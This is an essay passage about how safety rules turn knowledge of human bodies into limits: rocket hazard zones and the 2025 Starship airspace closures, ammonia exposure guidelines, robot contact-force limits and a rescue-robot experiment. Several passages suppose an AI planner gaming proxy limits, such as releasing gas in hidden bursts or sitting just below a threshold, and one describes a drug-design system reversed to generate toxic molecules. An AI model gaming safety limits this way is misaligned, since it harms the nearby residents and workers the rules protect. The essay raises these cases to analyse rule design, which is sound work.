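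For a larger rocket, the company needs the casualty calculation to decide where the zone ends. On land, the zone must include every place where a person's risk would exceed the individual limit, and every place where the population must be reduced to meet the collective limit. It must also contain, with 97% probability, all debris from a normal flight that could cause a casualty. Identifying that debris requires knowing what a human body can survive.

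Once the zone has been drawn, however, its definition does not refer to people. The FAA (2026) distributed a notice to pilots for the fifteenth flight of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket. It gives four coordinates enclosing about 110,000 square kilometres of the southern Indian Ocean and closes the airspace from the surface upwards without limit. The main closure lasts from 22:53 on 13 November 2026 until 01:14 the next morning, with later nights as backups. A planner could route aircraft around this zone without any model of humans.

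To protect an orbiting spacecraft that can carry people, the launch company can either show that the chance of a collision is at most 1 in 1,000,000 or stay 200 km away. Neither option requires it to know how many astronauts are on board.

The rule for aircraft is also a physical proxy. The company must keep the probability that dangerous debris hits an aircraft to 1 in 1,000,000 or less, and the collective casualty limit excludes people in aircraft. An airliner with hundreds of passengers therefore has the same limit as a small plane with only a pilot. This is simpler than tracking passenger numbers, but it treats hitting either plane as equally bad.

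Someone also has to guarantee that the zone is empty. Under the eCFR, this is the launch company's job, and it must watch the area closely enough to confirm the assumptions in its safety analysis. It also needs agreements with the maritime and air traffic authorities to warn ships and aircraft. At sea, a boat's crew have to read the warning and comply, and someone has to notice if they don't. An AI running the launch would need sensors that can tell a fishing boat from floating rubbish, even if it knew nothing about how debris injures people. Clearing an area therefore still requires knowing where people are, though it takes a check for anyone inside instead of a forecast of the population.

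### Two ways to deal with toxic gas

For rockets that burn toxic propellants, the regulations let a company either keep people away from the gas or calculate the risk to them. Both options are available for launches and for work on the ground (FAA, 2024). In either case, the company first works out the worst possible release or the largest credible one.

| Information needed | Toxic containment | Toxic risk assessment |
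|---|---|---|
| Bodies | The concentration and duration that cause casualties | The same |
| Location | Whether anyone is in the area the gas could reach | Everyone who might be exposed, on land, ships, offshore structures and aircraft |
| Behaviour | Whether people will leave in time, if the plan relies on evacuation | The effect of any protective measures in the calculation |
| Preferences | None | None |

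A company that chooses containment can evacuate the area, be ready to evacuate it, or launch only when the wind would carry any release away from people. Waiting for the right wind requires the least information about people. The company needs only a threshold from toxicologists, a weather forecast and a direction in which there is nobody. It doesn't need to know whether the town on the other side has 500 inhabitants or 50,000.

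If the company chooses to assess the risk, it has to submit population data and show that the launch meets the casualty limits. This is more work, but it may allow a launch that containment would prevent, such as one where the gas has a very low probability of reaching a few people.

The ammonia plant could do some of this by waiting to vent a tank until the wind would carry the gas away from the town. But a rocket can stay on the pad until the weather changes, while a working plant can leak by accident in any wind, so waiting can't replace the rest of the plant's safety case.

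### Starship over the Caribbean

In 2025, two Starship explosions tested the system over busy airspace. SpaceX launches Starship from the Texas coast on a route that crosses the Caribbean before it reaches the open Atlantic. When it approved the launches in 2022, the FAA predicted a "minor or minimal" effect on air traffic, according to Salon's *We're too close to the debris* (2026), a reprint of a ProPublica investigation.

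The FAA uses two types of zone for aircraft. Pilots learn about *aircraft hazard areas* before the launch and stay out of them. *Debris response areas* are a backup that controllers activate only after something has gone wrong, as AVweb's *FAA Warns of Growing Space Launch Risks to Aircraft* explains. Aircraft may therefore be inside a response area when it becomes a keep-out zone.

This happened on 16 January 2025, when Starship's seventh flight exploded. *We're Too Close to the Debris* (Vogell, Philip and Waldron, 2026) uses flight data to reconstruct what the aircraft did. A Delta airliner flying from Puerto Rico to Atlanta turned sharply south to leave the debris zone, and 20 other planes appear to have made sudden turns to leave or avoid it. The airspace stayed closed for 86 minutes, and dozens more flights probably had to change course. Debris damaged none of the planes. In March, another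 Starship exploded and the FAA again had to close airspace with little or no warning.

The closure in January also created a danger. Planes that waited or took longer routes burned extra fuel, and *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris* (Head, 2026) reports that three declared fuel emergencies. One was carrying 283 people, and its pilot crossed the debris zone to reach an airport. The pilot presumably judged that running out of fuel was more likely to kill the people on board than the debris was.

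A planner given only the zone's coordinates could not have made this judgement and would have kept the plane outside until its fuel ran out. Whoever wrote the rule could add an exception for aircraft short of fuel without giving the planner a model of people, but they would have to think of every such conflict in advance. If the planner could represent the zone's purpose of preventing deaths and estimate the risk on each side of its boundary, it could deal with conflicts that nobody had foreseen.

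Neither casualty limit counts the burden on those who were kept out. Delays, missed connections and a frightening hour in a holding pattern are not casualties, so a launch that causes all of them can still satisfy the rules. A welfare constraint would count them, but writing one would also mean deciding how many delayed passengers one successful test flight justifies, which requires some knowledge of what the passengers want.

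People outside SpaceX and the government can't easily check how well the zones matched the debris, because neither SpaceX nor the FAA has published data on where it fell. SpaceX called the reports of danger "misleading" and maintained that no aircraft had been at risk, according to The Independent's *FAA issues stark warning over new threat from above*. In October 2026, Vogell and Philip (2026) obtained a heavily redacted accident report, which they describe in *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship*. The report showed that SpaceX had used tourists' videos to help track the debris, but the FAA withheld anything that would indicate where it landed.

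The FAA's account suggests that the zones were roughly but not completely right. In a safety alert dated 8 January 2026, the agency told pilots that debris from past accidents had fallen "within or near" the response areas, as Vogell and Philip reported in *FAA warns airlines about safety risks from rocket launches, urges 'extreme caution'*. It also warned that it doesn't activate these areas everywhere debris can fall, for example over oceans without radar coverage, where controllers can't see aircraft and so can't clear them from the area. The FAA adjusted its practices during 2025, but that October the largest pilots' union still questioned whether there was a suitable process for responding to such accidents.

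### Fewer limits on a growing number of launches

Aircraft can't enter the most dangerous part of an FAA hazard area, but some may cross the outer part. Until June 2026, Head reports, the FAA allowed at most 6,412 aircraft to do so in any 12 months, which gave it 95% confidence that falling space debris would not cause a fatal accident in 80 years. That month it removed the limit, which had linked its hazard areas to the number of accidents it would accept.

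These figures fit a risk of about 1 in 10 million per crossing. At 6,412 crossings a year, there would be about 513,000 in 80 years, with about a 5% chance of at least one fatal accident. The FAA had reached only around 30% of the cap, so removing it did not immediately change the number of flights. But officials had estimated that traffic would reach the cap at 640 launches and re-entries a year, and the FAA expects 10,000 a year by 2035, according to The Vanguard USA's *FAA proposes five rules to ease Part 450 launch licensing* (2026).

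If each operation still exposed about ten aircraft at the same risk, 10,000 operations would mean about 100,000 crossings and a 1 in 100 chance of a fatal accident every year. The real figure could be much lower, since more predictable rockets need smaller hazard areas and the FAA may find better routes. Still, a zone can only limit the risk to each aircraft that crosses it. The number of deaths over the years also depends on how many aircraft cross and how often rockets fly, and the cap controlled this total.

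The limit on expected casualties has a similar weakness, because it applies to each launch separately. An AI that planned launches under this rule would have no reason to prefer one launch to a hundred, provided each met the limit.

The FAA proposed further changes in October 2026, two of which would change how much a company needs to know about people. According to Executive Gov's *Sean Duffy Unveils 5 FAA Rules to Streamline Space Licensing* (2026), a company whose rocket relies on physical containment would draw the hazard area from the vehicle's energy instead of doing the existing hazard area analysis. This seems reasonable, because a more elaborate analysis adds little if the hazard can't physically leave the area and the area is empty.

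The other proposal concerns distant blasts. At present, the company must show every *hypothetical* location where a member of the public would face too high a risk. The Vanguard USA explains that, under the proposal, the company would only have to consider places where people are now. This would save work on empty land, but the result would depend on an accurate population map. If campers stayed in a field that the map showed as empty, the new analysis would leave out the risk to them, which the current one includes.

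## Chemical releases and concentration limits

The ammonia plant may leak in any wind, so its owners have to decide how much gas the people downwind may breathe. They need to turn "no one is harmed" into a limit they can check with a gas sensor, such as "the ammonia at the fence stays below 30 parts per million".

Dalrymple and colleagues note that designers can sometimes define harm for a particular setting. A concentration limit is one such definition. To set one, the owners have to decide which injuries count, how long people might breathe the gas, how frail those people might be and where they are. The owners can settle the location by assuming, as before, that someone is always standing at the fence. For the other decisions, they can use figures that toxicologists have already worked out.

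### The published limits for ammonia

In the United States, a federal advisory committee develops Acute Exposure Guideline Levels (AEGLs) for accidental releases of toxic chemicals. They apply to the general public, including children and people with asthma, and to emergency exposures of ten minutes to eight hours. There are three tiers. Above the first, people could feel discomfort or irritation that goes away when the exposure ends. Above the second, they could suffer lasting injury or have trouble escaping. Above the third, their lives could be in danger. EPA's *Ammonia Results*, a page from the US Environmental Protection Agency, lists these values in parts per million (ppm):

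| Tier | 10 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: discomfort | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2: lasting injury or impaired escape | 220 | 220 | 160 | 110 | 110 |
| 3: danger to life | 2,700 | 1,600 | 1,100 | 550 | 390 |

"No one is harmed" could refer to any of these rows. For a one-hour leak, the limit is 1,100 ppm if harm means death, 160 ppm if it means lasting injury, and 30 ppm if it includes stinging eyes. Toxicologists can describe what happens above each value, but whoever writes the rule has to choose the row. A casualty constraint that covers injuries corresponds to the 160 ppm row. A welfare constraint would be at least as strict as the 30 ppm row, which still leaves out the cost of a ruined fishery.

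Effects become gradually more likely as the concentration rises, with no sudden change at any of the limits. People with unusual sensitivities may experience effects below the limit.

### How the committee derived them

The National Research Council's *Acute Exposure Guideline Levels for Selected Airborne Chemicals* (2008) bases its first-tier value for ammonia on an experiment in which six volunteers breathed 30 ppm for ten minutes and two noticed faint irritation. It uses the same value for all exposure durations because people tend to get used to mild irritation.

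The second tier was harder to set because doctors had described many people with lasting lung damage from ammonia, but nobody had measured how much gas those patients had breathed. The committee therefore used a milder effect, irritation bad enough to hamper escape. In a 1977 experiment, volunteers with no experience of ammonia spent two hours in a chamber at 110 ppm, and the most sensitive called the irritation "offensive". At 140 ppm some found it unbearable, and none stayed for the full two hours. The committee chose 110 ppm as its starting point, so this limit on bodily injury is based on what volunteers reported feeling and when they left the chamber.

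Nobody can run such an experiment for the third tier, and fatal accidents had not produced reliable measurements either. After a storage tank failed at Potchefstroom in South Africa and killed 18 people, analysts used software to reconstruct the gas cloud. One reconstruction implied that nobody would die after five minutes of exposure to about 34,000 ppm. The committee rejected this approach, partly because many survivors had been indoors or upwind and so had not breathed the calculated concentrations.

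It used mice instead. Experimenters expose groups of animals to different concentrations for a fixed time and fit a curve to the share that die. This curve is a *dose-response relation*, which gives the probability or severity of injury at each level of exposure. Two studies of one-hour exposures put the concentration that kills 1% of mice at 3,317 and 3,374 ppm.

The committee then divided by *uncertainty factors*, which allow for differences between the test animals and the people the limit should protect. Its manual, the National Research Council's *Standing Operating Procedures for Developing Acute Exposure Guideline Levels for Hazardous Chemicals* (2001), generally uses 10, 3 or 1 for each kind of difference. The committee chose 1 for the difference between species because mice are more sensitive to irritant gases than other mammals. It chose 3 for differences among people because the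 reflex that closes the throat against ammonia is about three times less sensitive in the very old than in the young. Dividing 3,317 by 3 gives about 1,100 ppm, the one-hour value in the table.

A factor of 10 would have been more cautious. The committee argued that a larger factor would lower the half-hour limit to about 500 ppm, which volunteers had breathed for half an hour without lasting harm. That seems fair, although the volunteers wore half masks that kept the gas away from their eyes, and seven healthy people can't represent the population of a town.

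The value of 1,100 ppm now reflects the mice, the throats of people in their late eighties and a good deal of committee judgement. The toxicologists built a model of the human body beforehand and reduced it to a constant, much as a programmer compiles a program into instructions that a machine can run without the original text or the reasons behind it. The ammonia plant's AI receives only the constant, which on its own doesn't let the AI predict what any other exposure would do to anyone. Giving the constant to the planner therefore doesn't give the planner a human model.

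### Why duration matters

The values in the third row fall as the exposure gets longer, but they don't fall in proportion. Going from one hour to four hours halves the limit instead of quartering it. Toxicologists describe this with a *toxic load*:

> Toxic load = Cⁿ × t

Here C is the concentration, t is the time, and n is an exponent estimated separately for each substance. Exposures with the same toxic load should do about the same damage. If n is 1, only the product of concentration and time matters, a relationship called Haber's rule. For ammonia, n is about 2, so doubling the concentration does about as much damage as quadrupling the time.

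Suppose the plant's designers want to keep within the second tier, and they write the rule as an hourly average of at most 160 ppm at the fence. They compare two possible leaks:

- A slow leak produces 100 ppm for the whole hour. Its toxic load is 100² × 60 = 600,000.
- A brief leak produces 600 ppm for ten minutes and nothing for the other fifty. Its toxic load is 600² × 10 = 3,600,000.

Both leaks average 100 ppm, so both satisfy the rule. But the second has six times the toxic load of the first, and its peak is well above the ten-minute limit of 220 ppm. To protect people, the designers need a rule that also covers short periods, and sensors that take readings often enough to apply it. Otherwise, a planner looking for the cheapest way to release a given amount of gas might release it in bursts, which the hourly average would hide.

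The exponent depends on how a particular substance affects the body, so the designers can't use one substance's exponent for another. The National Research Council reports values from 0.8 to 3.5 across 20 gases and vapours. With an exponent of 3.5, the brief leak would have had 88 times the toxic load of the slow one, while with 0.8 its toxic load would have been lower than the slow leak's.

For the second tier, the committee departed from the formula at three of the five durations. The formula gives 380 ppm for ten minutes, but the committee kept the limit at 220 ppm because the higher value might impair escape. For four and eight hours, the formula gives about 78 and 55 ppm, but the committee set both limits at 110 ppm because the volunteers' irritation hardly got worse after the first half hour. A planner that inferred the formula from the rest of the table would get all three limits wrong.

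However, a capable planner could use the third row alone to recover the exponent and estimate the limit for a three-hour leak. The three tiers also show how steeply harm increases with dose, which the National Research Council counts as an advantage for emergency planners. The whole table therefore lets a planner make some predictions about bodies that it could not make from a single constant. Designers who want to keep even this knowledge out of the planner could put the table in the verifier and give the planner one number for each kind of leak.

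### What a full risk assessment adds

A limit at the fence is the same whether a leak drifts over a town or an empty field. In the Potchefstroom accident, whether people survived the same gas depended on where they were and which way they ran. Ten workers were within 50 metres of the tank. The seven who were outside died, and the three who stayed inside buildings survived. Between 50 and 100 metres, people who were indoors or upwind survived, while nearly everyone who was outside and downwind, or tried to escape downwind, died.

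A full assessment of a chemical release accounts for whether people are indoors or outdoors and for the weather. HSA's *Guidance on technical land-use planning advice* (2026), a draft from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, has separate sections on toxic effects outdoors and indoors, the share of time people spend in each, and the probability of different weather conditions. Weather affects how long gas stays near the ground as well as the direction it travels. After one railway accident, heavy fog held an ammonia cloud near the ground for a long time.

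Analysts also use the whole dose-response curve instead of a single point on it. In a hypothetical example, the curve gives anyone exposed to a concentration just under the limit a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. A leak that exposes everyone in an area to that concentration causes 0.005 expected deaths if 50 people live there and two if 20,000 do. The leak complies with the limit in both cases, so analysts need the curve and a population map to see the difference. This is the expected-casualties calculation from the launch rules, with the curve replacing the casualty area.

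Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses both approaches when it advises on building near hazardous sites. For each substance, it sets a *dangerous toxic load*, which defines the combinations of concentration and time that would produce a given level of harm. HSE's *Assessment of the Dangerous Toxic Load (DTL) for Specified Level of Toxicity* describes one of these levels as severe distress for almost everyone in the area, serious injuries for some and possibly death for the most susceptible. This is far worse than the threshold for either of the first two AEGL tiers. An AI that treated a British planning contour as the boundary of safety would be badly mistaken, even though both countries' figures are toxicity thresholds for ammonia. HSE's advice also gives weight to the possibility of many casualties, which a concentration limit does not measure.

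This kind of assessment needs a detailed model of humans, covering their locations, bodies and a few habits. Like the launch analysts, the plant's owners could keep that model in a verifier and give the planner only the results. The verifier would also be easier to keep up to date. In March 2026, the Irish regulator, HSA, proposed changing the dose-response curves in its guidance to match the recommendations of a Dutch government institute (*Cover Note Amendments to Guidance on TLUP*, 2026). Models of drifting gas change too. When HSE compared a newer one with one from the late 1970s, the newer model predicted shorter danger areas for the releases studied, including some of ammonia. If the verifier and planner are separate, analysts can replace the curve or the gas model and recalculate the planner's constant.

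### What the number leaves out

A rule based on limits doesn't cover a substance that has no limit. In 2001, the AEGL programme was meant to cover about 400 to 500 acutely toxic substances, according to the National Academies. The committee can also decline to set a value when the data are inadequate. This hardly matters for a plant that handles only ammonia, but an AI that invents new chemicals will routinely produce substances that aren't on any list. Unless the designers specify otherwise, a program that finds no limit for a substance may treat it as unrestricted.

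Mixtures have a related problem. Two irritant gases, each at 90% of its own limit, pass separate checks even though people are breathing both. The designers could add the two fractions and reject any total above 1. But this only makes sense if the gases affect the body in similar ways and don't make each other's effects worse, and someone would have to establish both conditions.

The fence limit also covers only the air. Ammonia dissolves readily in water, so a planner that has to keep the gas below 30 ppm might reasonably choose to spray the leak with water. Emergency crews do this too, but the UK government's *Compendium of chemical hazards* tells them to keep spills and contaminated run-off out of drains and rivers. A planner given only the air limit has no reason to contain the run-off. The gas would stay below the limit while the run-off went into the river and killed the fish that the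 town depends on. The run-off could also injure people. Public Health England's *Ammonia Toxicological Overview* (2015) notes that ammonia may be harmful by every route of exposure.

People can die from a chemical injury long after the exposure. The National Research Council describes a man who died 60 days after a farming accident and a woman who needed a breathing machine until she died three years after a tanker crash in Houston. If the company checked its rule by counting deaths on the day of a leak, it would have missed both. A concentration limit works better because it prevents the exposure. For ammonia, the second tier probably protects well against delayed injury, since unbearable irritation begins far below the concentrations that permanently damage the lungs. People get no such warning from a gas they can't smell or feel, so the committee would need direct evidence about its delayed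 effects.

The limits may not protect everybody either, as the committee acknowledges in its manual, because some people are "hyper-susceptible". The committee also cites a comparison of lethal doses in newborn and adult animals, in which a factor of 10 covered the difference for about 86% of 238 chemicals. For the remaining 14%, a limit set with the largest standard factor might still have been too high for the young. Which group a chemical belongs to therefore matters if there is a neonatal ward next to the site.

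Finally, a limit can lead a planner to operate just below it. A careful human operator who knows that 30 ppm makes eyes sting will probably try to stay far below that level. A planner that minimises costs may hold the plant at 29 ppm every day if that is cheaper, even though the committee set these values for emergencies of up to eight hours, not years of daily exposure. Running so close to the limit also leaves no room for a faulty sensor or for residents who react at lower concentrations. The designers could penalise every unit of ammonia the planner releases, even below the limit. But then they would have to decide how heavily to weigh a little extra irritation, which would bring the residents' preferences back into the calculation.

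### Predicting the toxicity of new substances

An AI could in principle fill the gaps in the list by predicting toxicity from a molecule's structure. *Benchmarking graph-based models for in-silico toxicity prediction in drug discovery* (Suárez-Barro, Vidal Aguiar and Lama Penín, 2026) tested how well this works for drugs. It compared about 20 models under the same conditions, using data about liver damage, heart problems, cancer and other effects. It scored them on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect.

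When they divided the molecules at random between training and testing, many test molecules closely resembled training ones, and the best model scored about 48. When they chose test molecules to be as unlike the others as possible, the same model scored 41. When they trained the models on older compounds and tested them on newer ones, that model scored 34 and the best of the others scored 37. These two harder tests lowered scores by about ten points on average. Most of the newer methods were only slightly better than simple or older ones.

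The chronological test is the most relevant to an AI that invents substances, because its inventions will always be newer than the data. A safety check that leans towards caution will also reject more safe substances. The model that did best on a measure that gives extra weight to catching toxic compounds wrongly flagged about 57% of the safe ones in the chronological test. A verifier built on that model would reject more than half of the planner's harmless inventions.

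Even accurate predictions of this kind wouldn't give the plant a concentration limit at its fence. The models in the benchmark classify a compound as toxic or not, usually according to a threshold that the user of the data doesn't know. They don't estimate how much of a gas someone can safely breathe for an hour. Suárez-Barro and colleagues point out that collecting suitable human data for such estimates would require impractical experiments. Predicting injury to a whole person is also harder than predicting whether a compound causes mutations in bacteria. The models did best at the bacterial task, probably because it is a controlled laboratory test with fewer complicating factors.

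It isn't clear how quickly this is improving. *Measuring AI Progress in Drug Discovery* (2025) reports that researchers altered a standard toxicity dataset in different ways after a 2015 competition, so a decade of results was no longer comparable. Its remedy was a public leaderboard that uses the original test data.

### When knowledge of bodies is the hazard

Better toxicity prediction would make the rule cover more substances, but it could also be used to design toxic ones. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes a drug-design system that normally penalised molecules it predicted to be toxic. When the researchers changed it to reward predicted toxicity, the system generated harmful molecules.

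Kumar and Garrabrant's reversed-sign argument concerned an AI with a model of human values, but this system had no model of what people value, believe or might do. It would have been useless for deceiving an inspector. Its model of what injures a body was enough to make the reversal dangerous. People reversed the penalty as a demonstration, but a thief or a careless programmer could make the same change.

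The weak scores on new compounds are somewhat reassuring, because a system that often misjudges unfamiliar molecules will also be wrong about some of the poisons it proposes. But a predictor that is too unreliable to protect a town may still help someone attack it, because a safety check fails if it misses one dangerous substance, while someone looking for a poison needs only one proposal to work.

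This makes a constant more attractive than its omissions suggest. Someone who stole the number 30 from the ammonia plant would learn almost nothing useful elsewhere, but someone who stole a good toxicity predictor could use it to search for new poisons. Putting the predictor in a separate verifier would deny the planner access to it, but the company would still have to guard it.

For substances without a limit, the company could avoid needing a predictor by requiring the AI to keep each one fully contained until toxicologists have studied it. To follow this rule, the AI would only need to know which substances are on the list and whether a vessel leaks. This would slow the work, because even a harmless new compound would have to wait for its tests.

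## Robots near people, from fences to a rescue experiment

A concentration limit at a fence protects people some distance from the hazard, but a factory robot may be within arm's reach of the worker it could hit. Engineers mainly prevent such injuries by putting a fence around the robot, fitting sensors that stop it when someone comes too close, or letting it touch people but limiting how hard. Each method requires more knowledge about people than the one before.

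The main standard is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). According to The Robot Report, its 2025 edition includes rules for robots that share a workspace with people, which used to be in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066. The standard doesn't apply to medical robots, household products or service robots in places open to the public (ISO, *Robotics*, 2025), so ISO could assume that anyone near the robot is an adult at work, not a toddler or a hospital patient.

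### Fences and distances

A robot behind a fence needs no information about people, but the fence's designers do, including how far a person can reach through or over it. If opening the gate switches the robot off, the gate must be far enough away for the robot to stop before anyone reaches it. A second standard, ISO 13855, covers where to place such gates, as well as light curtains and pressure-sensitive floors. The current edition is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024).

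Designers should also consider what workers want. Muttray, Melia and colleagues (2014), in *Kollaborierende Roboter*, a German report on robots that work alongside people, note that tampering with the safety devices of conventional robots has repeatedly led to accidents. One reason for the tampering was that workers couldn't see the production process properly, so they are more likely to leave a fence alone if they can see through it.

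Sensors can replace the fence. The robot keeps working while people move around it, and it stops if anyone comes closer than the *protective separation distance*. Certifico reproduces the definition from ISO/TS 15066, which is the shortest permissible distance between any moving hazardous part of the robot and any person in the shared workspace. The distance has to allow for everything that happens between the moment the sensor detects someone and the moment the robot is still:

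> Separation distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + robot's stopping distance + margins

Suppose a worker walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards the worker at 1.0. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then takes 0.3 seconds to stop, travelling another 0.2 metres as it brakes.

- The worker covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres.
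- The robot covers 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 metres before it starts to brake.
- The robot covers 0.20 metres while braking.

This comes to 0.94 metres. The margins allow for a hand that gets past the sensor before the sensor detects it, and for errors in measuring where the worker and the robot are. If the margins total 0.3 metres, the robot must begin to stop when the worker is 1.24 metres away.

ISO 13855 has a simpler formula for hazards that stay in one place, such as a press behind a light curtain. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the distance as S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z. K is the person's speed, 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2.0 for a moving arm. T is the response time of the whole system, and the last two terms are extra allowances. At walking speed and a response time of 0.4 seconds, K × T is the same 0.64 metres as before, but nothing is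 added for the robot's movement.

The walking speed in these formulas is a worst-case assumption about how a person will move. A worker who has stood at the same bench all morning probably won't walk into the robot in the next half second, but the system allows for it anyway. If it could reliably predict that the worker would stay put, the robot could keep working until they were only 0.6 metres apart. The system adds another 0.64 metres because it doesn't make that prediction. With this margin, it needs only to detect that something is there, so it can treat a trolley in the same way as a person.

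However, the bound doesn't cover running, jumping or falling, which the previous edition of ISO 13855 left out (ISO, 2010). Someone running at 4 metres per second covers 1.6 metres in the 0.4 seconds the robot takes to stop, which is more than the whole separation distance of 1.24 metres. The designers could allow for runners by increasing the distance to 2.2 metres, but the robot would then stop much more often for people who were just walking past. When they choose 1.6 metres per second as the constant, the designers make a small prediction that people in a factory usually walk, and the robot doesn't have to make that prediction itself.

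### When the robot may touch people

A robot can't keep its distance from a worker if both have to hold the same part. For jobs like this, the standards allow contact, provided that incidental contact doesn't result in pain or injury (*ISO/TS 15066 Explained*).

Ruling out pain as well as injury involves a judgement about welfare. German accident insurers had earlier recommended only a casualty constraint, which allowed any strain on the body short of bleeding wounds, fractures and other lasting damage to the skeleton. A rule against pain covers much more, including contacts that leave no mark. It is also easier to test, because an experimenter can stop when a volunteer first feels pain, whereas finding the force that causes a slight injury means injuring somebody.

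Muttray and colleagues at the University of Mainz ran the experiment for Germany's accident insurers. They pressed a square plunger, with a face of about 1.9 square centimetres, against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. At most points a machine raised the force by 5 newtons every second. (A newton is roughly the weight of a 100-gram apple.) The volunteers pressed a button when the feeling of pressure turned into barely noticeable pain, and the plunger withdrew. The researchers tested each point three times.

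People differed a lot. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, an English summary from the insurers' association, gives two examples:

| Point on the body | Most sensitive tenth felt pain by | Half felt pain by | Nine tenths felt pain by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chewing muscle | 9 N | 15 N | 26 N |
| Pad of the index finger | 35 N | 58 N | 102 N |

Women had lower thresholds than men, and metalworkers had higher ones than other volunteers at most points. Age made little difference. Muttray and colleagues warn that the physical units can mislead, because the forces and pressures are proxies for what people feel.

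In over 12,000 measurements, the researchers found 16 small bruises on ten people, all of which appeared only after repeated measurements at the same point. Staying below the pain threshold therefore seems to protect healthy people from injury as well, at least when the robot presses on them only once. The damage was probably cumulative. A limit on each contact would not stop a robot from pressing on the same thigh every few minutes, though the standards treat each clamping as an unwanted event whose cause somebody has to investigate.

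### Whom the study left out

The researchers had good medical reasons for choosing healthy volunteers, but their results therefore describe only healthy people. They excluded anyone who was pregnant, took blood thinners or painkillers, or had a clotting disorder, osteoporosis, a skin disease, chronic pain or one of many neurological, psychiatric and orthopaedic conditions. The oldest volunteer was 66, and half were under 32. Some people declined because they were afraid of pain, so the volunteers were probably less anxious than average. Muttray and colleagues think this matters little, because they expect people who work beside robots to be less anxious too.

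That may be true of anxiety, but many of the excluded people do work in factories. A worker who takes blood thinners may bruise badly from a force that feels only uncomfortable. Muttray and colleagues say their results don't apply to people who are ill.

They also didn't test the eyes or the larynx, because of the medical risk, or women's breasts, because these are especially sensitive to pain. They left out the feet because workers wear safety shoes. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, later tested another 112 people but left out the neck muscle, since their doctors thought a blow there might damage important nerves. Apart from the feet, the untested places are mostly ones where contact could do serious harm. To protect those places, designers may have to go back to keeping the robot at a distance.

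### From "no pain" to a number in the controller

Measurements can't set the rule's limit until someone decides how much pain is too much. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* reports on 40 men, tested at 29 points on the body, who said when pain began and when they could bear no more. Depending on the point, the average force at which pain began ranged from 24 to 107 newtons, and the average for the most they could bear was about four times as high, from 90 to 430 newtons. A rule against only unbearable pain would therefore have allowed a much more powerful robot.

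The next choice is whose pain threshold should set the limit. A 9-newton contact on the chewing muscle hurts about one in ten of the Mainz volunteers, and a 26-newton contact hurts about nine in ten. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, which measured impacts on 37 people, took the 75th percentile of its results as the representative value. If that were the limit, a contact at the limit would hurt about three quarters of such a group. Behrens and colleagues offer a formula that gives the limit for any percentile and any mix of men and women, so whoever uses it has to make the choice explicitly.

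The shape of the contact also matters. At the chewing muscle, half of the volunteers felt pain at 15 newtons or less. That force averages about 8 newtons per square centimetre over the plunger, but the median peak pressure was 66 because the edges and corners carried most of the force. A rule that limited only force would let a planner press a narrow edge into someone's arm, so the standards limit both force and pressure. Some companies had already rounded off their robots' tools after hearing the interim results.

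According to Behrens and colleagues, the Mainz study supplied only the pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066 for cases in which a fairly sharp part of the robot clamps the body. It often gets credit for the force limits as well. The limits for impacts and for blunt contact came from a survey of the literature and were meant to be preliminary, and DGUV says that nobody had verified them in experiments on people. These limits therefore rested on much weaker evidence than the Mainz experiment.

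For an impact, engineers also have to convert the force into something the robot can control before it hits anyone. Behrens and colleagues use a simple approximation:

> Peak force ≈ speed × √(moving mass × stiffness of the body part)

In an invented example, a robot arm with an effective moving mass of 9 kilograms hits a body part with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre. The square root of mass times stiffness is 300, so the arm produces about 150 newtons at 0.5 metres per second. If the limit is 75 newtons, the arm has to move at 0.25 metres per second or slower. Real tissue doesn't behave like a simple spring, and Behrens and colleagues call the formula a considerable simplification.

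"No pain" has now been converted into limits on pressure and force, and then into a maximum speed. As with the ammonia limit, the robot receives only the result, and a limit of 0.25 metres per second near the bench gives its planner almost no information about jaws or fingertips. If the company wanted more speed, the designers could instead give the robot the whole table of body parts, so that it could move faster near people's legs than near their heads. The robot would then need both a model of bodies and a way to tell where each part was.

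### A robot that intervenes

All three methods help a robot avoid *causing* an injury. The first law of robotics in Isaac Asimov's science fiction goes further, forbidding a robot either to injure people or to stand by while they come to harm. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built a robot that follows something like both halves of this law.

Their example is a robot and a person near a hole in the ground. The person is walking towards the hole and the robot has four possible moves. Before choosing, it simulates each move and rates the danger to itself and to the person, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal:

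| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to person | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | They collide at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the move least dangerous for the person. Here it moves forward and to the right, and bumps into the person to stop them from falling in.

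Winfield and colleagues tested the idea on small wheeled robots in an arena of about two metres by two, with a second robot, H, standing in for the person. The rescuing robot, A, could detect a virtual hole that H couldn't. Every half second, a simulator on a nearby laptop simulated the next ten seconds for about 30 possible moves by A and compared the results. It assumed that H would continue in a straight line at the same speed. When the simulation showed H entering the hole, A left its route and drove into H's path. Every time, H's obstacle avoidance then turned it away from the hole, and A went back to its errand.

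With two robots heading for the hole, A saved neither in about 14 of 33 runs. It saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. H and H2 started at equal distances from the hole, and the simulation gave A no reason to prefer either. In the run that Winfield and colleagues show, A tried to save both and reached neither in time. When A succeeded, it was because noise had made one robot start slightly early or slightly closer, so A detected that robot's danger first.

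Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for breaking ties, but they thought ethicists should help write it. That is reasonable for a rule that might favour children over adults, for example. For two identical robots, a coin toss would have been fair and better than dithering. It would probably have saved at least one in most runs, since A was reliable when it had only one to save.

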